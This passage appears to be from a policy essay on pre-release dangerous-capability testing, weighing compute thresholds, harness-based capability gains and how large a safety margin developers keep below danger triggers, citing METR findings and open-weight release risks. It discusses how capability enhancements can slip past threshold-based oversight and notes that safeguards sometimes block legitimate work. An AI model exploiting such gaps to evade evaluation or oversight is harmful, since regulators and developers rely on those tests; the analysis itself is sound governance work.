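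This matters less for models already above the compute threshold, since the rules apply to them whatever harness people use. Smaller models, including many open-weight ones, are harder to cover. Lowering the threshold would bring in more of them, but also many harmless models. Davidson and colleagues recommend adding rules for enhancements and for how people use models, because systems that track large collections of AI chips can't detect enhancements that need little compute. In the EU, the European Commission can partly address the problem by designating a model below the threshold as a systemic risk, based on criteria that include its autonomy and the tools it has access to. But somebody has to notice the gain in capability first, and compute thresholds are attractive mainly because they don't depend on that.

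### The case against large margins

If a developer keeps a large safety margin and holds back a model that is 18 points short of a danger level, users lose months of useful work, and the gain the developer feared may never come. METR's small result in 2024 supports this objection to large margins, as do the later comparisons in which two working harnesses usually differed by less than 10 points. METR tentatively concluded that it isn't easy to make a model dramatically more capable once its developer has competently trained it to act as an agent.

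A very large margin also makes the test of little use for distinguishing between models. If the trigger were 23% for every release, nearly every capable model might exceed it. Staff might start to treat the trigger as a formality, or the company might quietly raise it. Anthropic's argument about competition also applies, since a careful developer that waits may lose customers to one with no margin.

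However, the evidence for small gains comes mostly from ordinary tasks. METR noted that its tasks did not focus on dangerous abilities, and that dangerous abilities might have more room for easy improvement because OpenAI had optimized for them less. That room may be even greater now that some developers deliberately leave such tasks out of training. A margin based on programming benchmarks could therefore be too small for biology or hacking, where the margin matters most.

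Crossing the trigger also doesn't have to delay release, because a developer can release the model with extra safeguards, as Anthropic did with Fable 5.1. Constantin puts the compute overhead of OpenAI's new monitoring at about 20%, and safeguards sometimes block legitimate work. But they burden users much less than withholding the model would, so a developer can reasonably start using them early.

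This reply works well for models behind an API but poorly for open weights, where the only precaution certain to last is not to publish. A developer that re-tests often, watches for new harnesses and can tighten its safeguards within days has little need for a margin as large as 18 points on ordinary tasks. The case for a large margin is much stronger for a dangerous ability in an open-weight model, because a mistake is permanent. The developer can still reduce the delay by offering the model through an API first and publishing the weights after outsiders have had several months to find better harnesses.
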